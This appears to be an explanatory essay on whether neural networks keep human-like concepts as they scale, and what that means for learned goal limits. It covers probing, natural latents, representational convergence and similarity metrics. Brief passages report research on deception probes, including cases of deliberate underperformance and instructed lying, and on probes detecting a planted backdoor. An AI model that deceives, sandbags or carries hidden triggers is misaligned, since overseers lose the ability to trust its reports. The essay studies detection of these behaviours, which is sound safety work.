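# Do human-like concepts persist inside larger and superhuman neural networks? The evidence and what it implies for limits on AI goals

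## What it means for a concept to persist, and why goal limits depend on it

Most modern AI systems use artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are learned from examples rather than set by rules a programmer wrote. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring but does not directly choose what the network learns from them. Much of AI safety research examines whether what the network learns matches what the developer wanted.

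A *goal bound* is a limit on what an AI system pursues or how far it goes, such as a cap on the resources it uses, a condition under which it stops, or a ban on certain effects. A developer can enforce some bounds from outside, with a valve or a budget. The system has to learn others, and a learned bound always depends on concepts. For example, "Take no more than 1,000 litres from the lake" depends on what counts as coming from the lake. If that concept shifts as the system grows more capable, the bound shifts too, even if its wording stays the same.

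### Representations, concepts and directions

When a network processes an input, its units take on numerical values. The list of those values at a chosen point in the network is the *representation* of the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector (an ordered list of numbers) to each input.

A *concept* is a distinction that a person or a network draws between cases. For example, "the king is in check" divides chess positions into two groups. The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, which for "in check" is every position in which the king is under attack. Many concepts come in degrees. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a study of a self-taught chess program, therefore treats a concept as any function that takes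 a position and returns a number, such as 1 or 0 for check, or a whole number for the difference in pawns. A concept need not have a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside networks, allows for concepts that a network uses and that no human language describes.

The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of representations. In a toy network whose representations have only two numbers, each chess position is a point on a plane. If positions with the king in check cluster towards the upper right and all others towards the lower left, the arrow from the second cluster to the first is the direction for "in check". Suppose this arrow is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A position's score is its first number times 0.6 plus its second number times 0.8. A position at (2, 1) scores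 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, while one at (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2, so a cut-off at 1 separates them. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that finds such an arrow from labelled examples. McGrath and colleagues fitted theirs on up to 100,000 chess positions, without changing the network, and tested them on 30,000 others. They also fitted probes to the raw board, to a network with random connection strengths and to random labels, because a probe that does equally well on those has found nothing that the network learned. A concept is *decodable* when a probe predicts it from the network's representations more accurately than such baselines do.

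Researchers can also add the arrow to a representation to push the network's behaviour towards the concept. A direction used this way is called a *steering vector*. Adding twice the arrow to the position at (−1, 0.5) moves it to (0.2, 2.1), where it scores 1.8, and the rest of the toy network now computes as if the king were in check. If behaviour changes as expected, that is evidence that the direction matters to the computation.

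Some concepts don't fit this picture. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite features that lie along curved surfaces or are spread over several interacting parts of the space.

### An invented example: 1,000 litres from the lake

In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages a town's water supply and may take at most 1,000 litres a day "from the lake". During training, only the lake pump runs, and the developers penalise the system for every day the pump delivers more than 1,000 litres. The system learns to stay within the cap. Later the town connects a well, and the system draws 3,000 litres a day from it on top of 1,000 from the lake pump.

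By then the system also has a better *world model*, which is what it has learned about how the world is structured and behaves. The early world model was coarse and included little more than the pump, the pipes and the lake level. The later one also includes groundwater and the fact that 60% of the well water seeps out of the lake.

| Day | Lake pump | Well | "From the lake", old reading | "From the lake", richer reading |
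|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, within the cap | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Training, over the cap | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| After the well opens | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

On the old reading, "from the lake" means "through the lake pump", so the system takes 1,000 litres and complies. On the richer reading, it means "out of the lake, by whatever route". The well adds 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800 litres, so the system takes nearly three times its limit. To comply on this reading, the system could draw only about 1,667 litres a day from the well, even with the lake pump off.

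The training data does not favour one reading over another. If p is the litres through the lake pump and w is the litres from the well, the old reading counts p and the richer one counts p + 0.6w. On every training day w is zero, so the two formulas give the same number. A probe trained on those days scores perfectly whichever formula supplies the labels, and testing it on a thousand more days of the same kind would not distinguish them. Other formulas also fit every training label, such as total water delivered, p + w, which comes to 4,000 on the later day.

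The hydrology is sound. *The Effect of Ground-Water Withdrawals on Surface Water*, a United States Geological Survey guide, explains that a well near a stream or lake first intercepts groundwater that would have reached it and, at higher pumping rates, pulls water out of it.

The ambiguity also arose in a real dispute. In 1943 Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska agreed to divide the water supply of the Republican River basin, but the agreement doesn't mention groundwater. From 1961 the officials who calculated each state's use counted wells in the sediment along the streams. They left out wells on higher ground because they lacked the data to estimate their effect on the rivers. Kansas later sued over Nebraska's pumping. McKusick (2000), in *First Report of the Special Master*, an examiner's report to the US Supreme Court, concluded that pumping counts against a state's share to the extent that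 it depletes the streams. The Court agreed, according to Justia's case summary, *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015). The states settled on accounting procedures in 2002 but later returned to court, and the Court amended the procedures because they risked serious errors in dividing the water.

McKusick found that the link between wells and streams was widely known before the states drafted the agreement, so ignorance of hydrology does not explain the dispute. The states had not settled how the limit applied to every well, but they had a text, minutes of the negotiations and a court. A limit that exists only in a network's learned connections has none of these, and how it applies to new cases depends on what training happened to produce.

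### Four questions behind one good probe score

Suppose the town's engineers probe the upgraded system for "litres from the lake" and get an excellent score on the old kind of day. That score alone would not show that the concept has survived and that the cap is safe, because that conclusion involves four separate questions.

The probe's score is evidence about whether the concept is still decodable, but a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing their scores with those on random labels. They also note that a probe fitted at one checkpoint, a saved copy of a network partway through training, performs worse on another. If the engineers' old probe fails on the upgraded system, the concept may still be there along a different direction, and a newly fitted probe might find it.

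*Does the concept keep the same extension on new cases?* A high score on familiar cases cannot show this, and real probes often track their labelled concepts less closely than their scores suggest. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested probes for 148 everyday concepts in an image-recognition network. For a concept such as "horse", the researchers trained an ordinary probe and collected horse-free images that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe without any horse images, using the wrongly flagged ones as its positive examples. These second probes still identified the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the ordinary ones relied heavily on things that tend to accompany the concept, as total water delivered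 does in the lake example.

A probe can fail on new cases even when the network still carries the information it was trained to detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tests deception probes trained on role-play scenarios against cases of insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A search found 8 to 15 components of the network's representation on which a role-play probe nearly matched one trained on the new cases. However, the search used labels from the new cases, which developers would not have before such cases arose.

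A network can represent a concept without using it in its decisions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's representation into 16,384 component features and ranked them twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped the answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is one model on one task, but the features most closely aligned with the probe were not a good guide to the ones that drove the answer.

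The reverse mismatch also occurs in image models that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that the middle-layer representations of the objects influenced the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but the objects' representations no longer affected the answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more radical doubt. It proposes that a linear direction reflects the probabilities of the model's possible answers, and predicts the labelled concept only to the extent that the labels line up with those answers. If this is right, a direction that engineers label "from the lake" may have more to do with what the system is about to output than with water.

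*Is the goal bound still attached to the concept?* This is the question that matters for the cap, and a "yes" to the other three does not answer it. The upgraded system could have both concepts, "through the lake pump" and "out of the lake", and both could be decodable, have stable extensions and be in use. It might forecast next month's water level from lake losses but decide when to stop from pump volume. Its cap would then limit the water it takes through the pump but not through the well. To find out, the engineers would have to vary the well and the pump separately and watch what the system does, or change one representation at a time and check whether the stopping point moves. Barez and colleagues consider evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results an inappropriate use of probes.

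Whether a concept should keep applying to the same things as a system learns more depends on what the limit was for. If the developers wrote the cap to protect the lake, they should want it to follow the richer reading once the system learns about seepage, and a concept that stayed exactly as it was would defeat their purpose. But if they wrote it to spare an ageing pump, they should want the old reading to stay.

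Some safety measures don't need all four answers. An outside monitor that reads a probe and shuts the system down needs the concept to be decodable and to keep its extension, but it doesn't need the system to act on the concept. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detected a hidden, deliberately planted behaviour in a language model almost without error, although the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the behaviour nor its trigger. A learned bound requires more, because the system's own decisions have to depend on the right concept.

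### What "more capable" can mean

Claims that concepts persist "as AI becomes more capable" cover three different comparisons, and most studies make only one of them.

Some researchers compare a smaller network with a larger one that was trained separately. Work on representational convergence studies the tendency of such networks to represent the same inputs more similarly as they grow. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also compares such networks, transferring probes and steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one. For the town, this corresponds to replacing the system with a bigger one. The replacement would have to learn the cap from scratch, perhaps again from days without a well, so similarity between the two networks' concepts would not be enough to transfer the cap.

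Other studies follow one network through further training. For example, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swaps steering vectors between a base model and versions of it further trained to follow instructions or do mathematics. Such studies come closest to the history of the lake system, whose cap was already in place when its world model grew. But such training usually changes a model only modestly, and may not teach it anything comparable to the discovery of groundwater.

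The remaining comparison is between human concepts and a *superhuman* system, one that performs above the best humans at a stated task. Most of the cases are chess and Go programs. Their skill need not extend beyond the board, and they play under fixed rules, so no case like the well arises. McGrath and colleagues combined two of the comparisons by probing AlphaZero at successive stages of its training, up to superhuman strength. But they fitted a new probe at each stage, which tests whether a concept is decodable at that stage, not whether it stays in the same place.

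The evidence includes theoretical arguments about whether capable learners should end up with shared concepts or alien ones, as well as experiments. Researchers have measured how similar networks are to one another as size increases, reused probes and steering vectors across models and versions, and compared networks with people and brains. They have also searched superhuman game programs for concepts that human experts already know and ones that are new to them, and tested concepts on unfamiliar cases.

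## Theoretical reasons to expect shared concepts, or alien ones

One reason to expect shared concepts is that the world may favour some concepts over others. A litre of air contains a vast number of molecules, but predicting how it will affect the far side of a room takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalised this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their state, that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth expects that this, if true, would dramatically simplify alignment, because AI systems would reliably learn roughly the concepts people have.

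A commenter under Wentworth's post accepted that the world has useful abstractions but doubted that they are unique, since rival scientific schools describe the same phenomena in different terms. Usefulness alone would not give people and AI systems the same concepts. Wentworth's mathematical account of the hypothesis identifies natural abstractions with information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his work, separates this account from the hypothesis itself, and either could fail without the other.

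### The natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different *latent variables*. These are quantities an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

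Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Λ screens off the parts from one another. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post, also titled *Natural Latents*, has a weaker redundancy condition for systems with many parts. Leaving out any one part must not change what can be inferred about the latent.

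For example, two playing cards from the same pack might each show the pack's colour, red or blue, and a random number of their own. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the cards have nothing else in common. Bob might think in terms of the pack's serial number instead. If his latent accounts for everything the cards have in common, then the cards are independent once he knows it. But if he were still unsure of the colour, seeing one card would tell him the colour on the other, so they wouldn't be independent. Bob's latent must therefore determine the colour, whatever else it contains.

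Conversely, only natural latents guarantee translation to every Bob who satisfies the assumptions. Suppose Alice's latent can't be determined from one of the parts alone, say X₁. Bob could then use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent would not be a function of his.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has error terms. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either part. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is then at most

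ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so ε_med is zero. The other latent is the median of the first batch, which is whichever side came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median, except when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second median is in real doubt for only about 6% of possible coins, each contributing at most one bit. The exact calculation gives ε_red = 0.058 bits, and the bound is twice that, or about 0.12 bits. An agent that thinks in exact biases therefore implicitly has the coarser concept "favours heads" too.

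Neither quantity is quite a natural latent. No batch of flips reveals the exact bias. The median is easy to recover but doesn't mediate well, because coins that land heads 55% and 90% of the time have the same median and produce very different second batches. On a normal approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only one bit. Rounding the bias to the nearest 10% would capture more, but more coins would then lie near a boundary, where estimates from the two batches can round to different values. Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long run of rolls, but they give no error figure for this.

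Some systems have no natural latent. For example, two flips of a biased coin reveal too little about the bias for even an approximate one to exist. It is also unclear to what extent the theorem applies when the parts are informative about a latent without determining it. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that any system with an approximate natural latent of this looser kind also has one of the stricter kind, but an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports a "fatal flaw" in the proof and describes the problem as still open.

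### When agents differ in data, needs or computing power

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. In the lake example, if the early and later versions of the system agreed about every training day, a natural latent linking the pump readings to the lake level would carry over. But no training day included a running well, so the theorem doesn't determine how "from the lake" applies to well water, even if the old concept survives intact.

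Wentworth and Lorell offer a partial remedy for differences in data in *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*. If a latent stays natural however one reweights a mixture of data sources, it is also approximately natural within each source. This could help when a person and an AI system have seen the same kinds of data in different proportions. It doesn't help with a source that was missing from the mixture, such as the well.

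The theorem also applies only to a Bob who already explains everything the two parts have in common, and a system with no use for that explanation may never learn it. A thermostat, for example, only has to register whether a room is above 20°C, and nobody could recover the exact temperature from that. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a system that needs to predict one part from another might settle on a natural latent. It is the smallest summary that is enough for that prediction, which suits a system with limited capacity to pass information along. They present this as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

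That intuition weakens as capacity grows. A reader reviewing the 2023 post pointed out that a system with a lot of computing power could replace the concept "tree" with a complete classification of trees. The theorem guarantees that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's, so the information needed to pick out trees would still be there. But that function could be very complicated, so a linear probe might miss it.

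### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues argue for shared representations from how developers train networks. They propose three pressures, which they call hypotheses.

*More tasks leave fewer solutions.* Any representation good enough for a hundred tasks is also good enough for the first ten of them, so each added task can only shrink the set of acceptable representations or leave it unchanged. In the lake example, one training day with the well running would rule out the reading "through the lake pump", provided the penalty was based on the water the lake actually lost.

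*Larger networks find the common solution more easily.* If one representation is best for a given kind of training, two small networks may both be unable to express it and so learn different substitutes. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best one.

Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, and that this bias grows with size. The bias could offset the variety that size might otherwise add, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

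Each pressure depends on an assumption that could fail. More tasks narrow the options only if the new tasks distinguish between them. The argument from size assumes that there is a single best representation, or at least a small family of similar ones. The argument from simplicity assumes that the simplest solution is the one people have in mind. In the lake example, "through the lake pump" is simpler than a formula that includes seepage, so a preference for simplicity would favour the reading that fails to protect the lake.

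Huh and colleagues also describe what the networks might be converging on. In their idealised world, a series of events produces observations such as images or captions. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best such network places its representations so that the similarity of any two observations equals, up to a constant,

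K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were independent. K is high when a and b occur together much more often than they would by chance.

To show that different kinds of observation lead to the same representation, Huh and colleagues assume that observations preserve all the information about the events. Each event must produce exactly one image and one caption, and no two events may produce the same image or the same caption. The images and captions then have the same co-occurrence probabilities as the events, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions arrive at the same K.

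An invented world shows why this step matters. It has four equally common events: a robin, a penguin, a garden and ice. Each pair of neighbouring events contains one bird and one place. In 80% of pairs, the robin appears with the garden or the penguin with the ice. In the other 20%, the robin appears with the ice or the penguin with the garden. If the captions call both animals "bird", the caption network cannot learn the difference between them.

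| Pair | Frequency relative to chance | K (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and garden, from images | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| Robin and ice, from images | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| "Bird" and garden, from captions | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| "Bird" and ice, from captions | 2.0 | 0.69 |

A larger model or more training would not close this gap, because the captions don't contain the distinction. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only when observations lose no information. In other cases, they suggest similarity will rise to a limit set by the information the two kinds of input share and by each model's capacity.

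Even in the idealised world, K fixes only the relations between representations. Two networks could have identical similarities between their representations even if one set is rotated relative to the other. A probe direction found in the first network would then have to be rotated in the same way to work on the second.

Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems trained to do well on many tasks. A system built for one purpose may use shortcuts, or representations that work for that purpose but have little to do with reality. They also note that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

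### Olah's curve

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a less reassuring forecast in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, expected how easy networks are to understand to rise and fall as they improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer until performance reaches about human level. Beyond that, Olah conjectured, networks move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

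The evidence for the middle of the curve was Olah's experience with image classifiers, such as finding InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Hubinger's post has no measurements for the part beyond human level. Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his views in a reply. When another reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate, but expected it to have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand them with effort, and expected the later part of the curve to consist of very useful concepts that take more and more work to grasp.

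Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, found the evidence weak. The classifiers' concepts looked close to human ones, but researchers mostly didn't know how the networks computed them. When researchers searched widely enough for the images that most strongly activated a unit, they got bizarre pictures that resembled nothing, which suggested to him that nobody really understood what the unit represented. He added that a system could use simple concepts that are hard to find. People, for example, understand their own concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

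*AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, contains a similar forecast made independently of Olah's. It puts the turning point later, with systems ten times more intelligent than people probably still using concepts that people can understand, and only much stronger systems finding better, alien ones. Neither forecast gives a mechanism that would determine where the turning point is. "Human level" also differs by task, so a single network could be past the turning point in Go and well short of it in everything else.

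Olah's curve is compatible with the natural latents theorem. A superhuman system could use concepts that no person has, and the human concepts would still follow from them as coarser summaries, just as a coin's exact bias tells you whether it favours heads. The human concepts would then be recoverable in principle, but the system's choices might depend on the finer ones.

### Same behaviour, different internals

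*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that good performance implies good representations. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every input, and the output of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture.

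The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which of 15 variants to develop further, so nobody had to aim for a skull. The second had the same architecture but new random weights. The researchers trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors, and its picture matched the original.

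The two networks represented the skull very differently. The Picbreeder network established left-right symmetry in its early layers and kept it, and it had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The conventionally trained network built the two sides separately and became symmetric only at the output, after 12 internal layers. Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. This could open the mouth or close one eye in the Picbreeder network's image while leaving it recognizable as a skull, but it produced meaningless distortions in the other network's image.

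They call the second pattern a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. The researchers also tested whether the conventional network has tidy features that rotating its representations would reveal. They re-expressed the representations along their main directions of variation, and they moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The conventional network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other images.

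The cause may be the order of learning. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features built on that symmetry. Conventional training optimized for the finished image from the start. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference, because when researchers in an earlier study used it to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also treats training as important beyond the task itself, with a theorem about how the training procedure selects among equivalent representations.

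The skulls show that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ internally. This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, because their argument depends on training for a variety of tasks, and each skull network draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but leave the experiment to future work. The network might at some point learn that all skulls are symmetric, or it might just add more fragments and make fewer errors.

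The evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have had one general method of adding, or its separate methods may have become good enough to hide the difference. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up on the same hypothesis, notes that the two kinds of representation can't be distinguished by training error and that both remain hard to study.

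Fracture matters for a learned limit because correcting one fragment may leave the others unchanged. If the town's system had one mechanism for pump water and another for well water, penalties on pump days would train only the first. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point in terms of interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system, such as switching on the well. Two representations can be equivalent for everything a network has observed and still predict different results after an intervention.

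### What would count against each theory

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | If two systems make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, and a natural latent exists there, it is recoverable from any latents that fully explain how the parts are related | A system that meets the assumptions, but from whose latents even very flexible probes cannot recover the natural latent |
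| Three convergence pressures | Separately trained general-purpose networks become more alike with size and variety of tasks, up to a ceiling set by their inputs | Larger networks stay equally different, or grow further apart, when trained on the same rich data |
| Olah's curve | Human concepts become easier to find up to about human level on a task, then harder | The concepts stay just as easy to find far beyond human level, or become harder to find well before it |
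| Fractured representations | Conventionally trained networks handle one concept with separate mechanisms in different contexts, even when their answers are right | Changing the concept in one context reliably changes it in all the others |

The natural latents prediction is the hardest to test. Researchers would first have to choose the parts, show that a natural latent exists over them and identify the network's own latents. If a probe then found nothing, a defender could blame any of those steps or the probe. Testing Olah's curve also requires a measure of how alien a concept is that doesn't just reflect how hard researchers have looked.

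Similarity between networks would support Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, but it would not show that the concepts are human, since two superhuman systems could share concepts that no person has. Similarity between a network and people is also hard to interpret if the network learned from human text or labels, because it may have picked up human concepts by imitation. A program that learned only by playing against itself had no human examples to copy, so any human concepts in it need another explanation, such as the structure of the game.

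## Measuring whether larger networks represent the world more alike

Huh and colleagues predict that separately trained networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable. Testing this requires a score for how alike two networks are. To compute one, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network places close together, and how close. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and even networks of equal size can arrange inputs in the same way but rotated.

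### Two similarity scores

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* compares two networks using only each input's nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs with the most similar representations in each network, then calculate the fraction of the k that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all inputs.

In an invented example, six photographs each have a caption. An image network represents each photograph by a single number, a language model does the same for each caption, and k is 2.

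| Input | Image network | Language model | Nearest two, image network | Nearest two, language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0 | 0 | swan, heron | swan, heron | 1 |
| Swan | 1 | 1 | duck, heron | duck, heron | 1 |
| Heron | 3 | 2 | swan, ferry | swan, duck | 0.5 |
| Ferry | 5 | 8 | heron, swan | bus, tram | 0 |
| Bus | 10 | 9 | tram, ferry | ferry, tram | 1 |
| Tram | 12 | 11 | bus, ferry | bus, ferry | 1 |

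The average is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The networks disagree mainly about the ferry, which looks like other things on water but is described like other forms of transport. The score is less impressive than it seems, because with n inputs, two unrelated networks would share k / (n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which here is 2 / 5 = 0.4.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each network, one shifts the representations so that they average zero, then multiplies each pair of representations number by number and adds up the products. This gives a table of similarities, K for one network and L for the other. CKA measures how close the two tables are to being proportional:

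CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² ).

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's representations does not change it. When each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.90 in the example. This value is high even though the ferry has completely different neighbours in the two networks, because the wide gap between the birds and the road vehicles accounts for most of the sum.

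### The 2024 finding

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using k = 10. Networks that could solve more of 19 image tasks were more alike. Forty-nine of the networks had the same small design and differed in their training images, some of which were synthetic, so competence across all 78 reflected training data as well as size.

They then compared networks across *modalities*, which are kinds of data such as images and text. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how much the models' neighbours overlapped. A network processes its input in successive layers, and nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so they scored every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours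 overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference still to be explained. The choice of measure also mattered, since their first attempts, with CKA, had shown only a "very weak trend", even between networks of the same modality. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also compares how far apart two networks place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and those distances may not matter.

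### Inflated scores and null calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each representation. The CKA of two unrelated networks grows roughly in line with d / n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the 2024 comparison. Neighbour overlap is much less affected because its chance level, k / (n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.01.

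The other cause is depth. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144. When Gröger and colleagues filled simulated layers with pure noise, the highest CKA kept rising as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

Their correction is *null calibration*, which compares the real score with scores from mismatched data:

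1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole computation.
3. Do this a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold that about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by the maximum score minus the threshold. If the result is negative, report zero.

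Suppose a small language model scores 0.30 for similarity to a vision model and a large one scores 0.40. If their thresholds are 0.10 and 0.24, the calibrated scores are (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.22 and (0.40 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.21, so the large model's apparent advantage came from its size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models of the kinds used in 2024. It reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks shared neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. They found the same pattern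 when they compared language models with video models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the negative half of this conclusion. The pair of layers that scores highest on the real data may not be the pair that scores highest after shuffling, so calibration can subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's real score. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. This drop could be predicted from properties of each model on its own, which suggests that it had little to do with how alike the models were. When the comparison used a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges, but the result for neighbours holds in both analyses.

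### More candidates for each neighbour

A set of 1,024 inputs may be too small to show what kind of neighbours the networks share. If it contains only two pictures of cars, they will probably be neighbours in both networks, whatever else the networks represent about cars. With millions of inputs, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model can be a caption naming the same make. The networks' neighbours then no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

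Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set from which neighbours are drawn. As the set grew from 1,024 to 15 million inputs, the nearest-neighbour overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The lower scores are still far above chance, but most of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filtering had missed. Pairs of models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so fine-grained agreement is possible at that density.

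The overlap did not fall when k was kept at 1% of the set as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" neighbourhoods in Gröger's study are really broad categories. The choice of k also affects the trend with capability. With a million inputs, stronger language models still matched the vision model better when k was 1% of the set, but no longer did when k was 10.

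*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours among a million lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues accept this but argue that the collapse still shows that vision and language models have not converged on one representation, since two identical networks would share neighbours at every scale. The two points are compatible. The models increasingly agree about broad categories, at least across the range tested in 2024, but there is no sign that they agree about fine distinctions.

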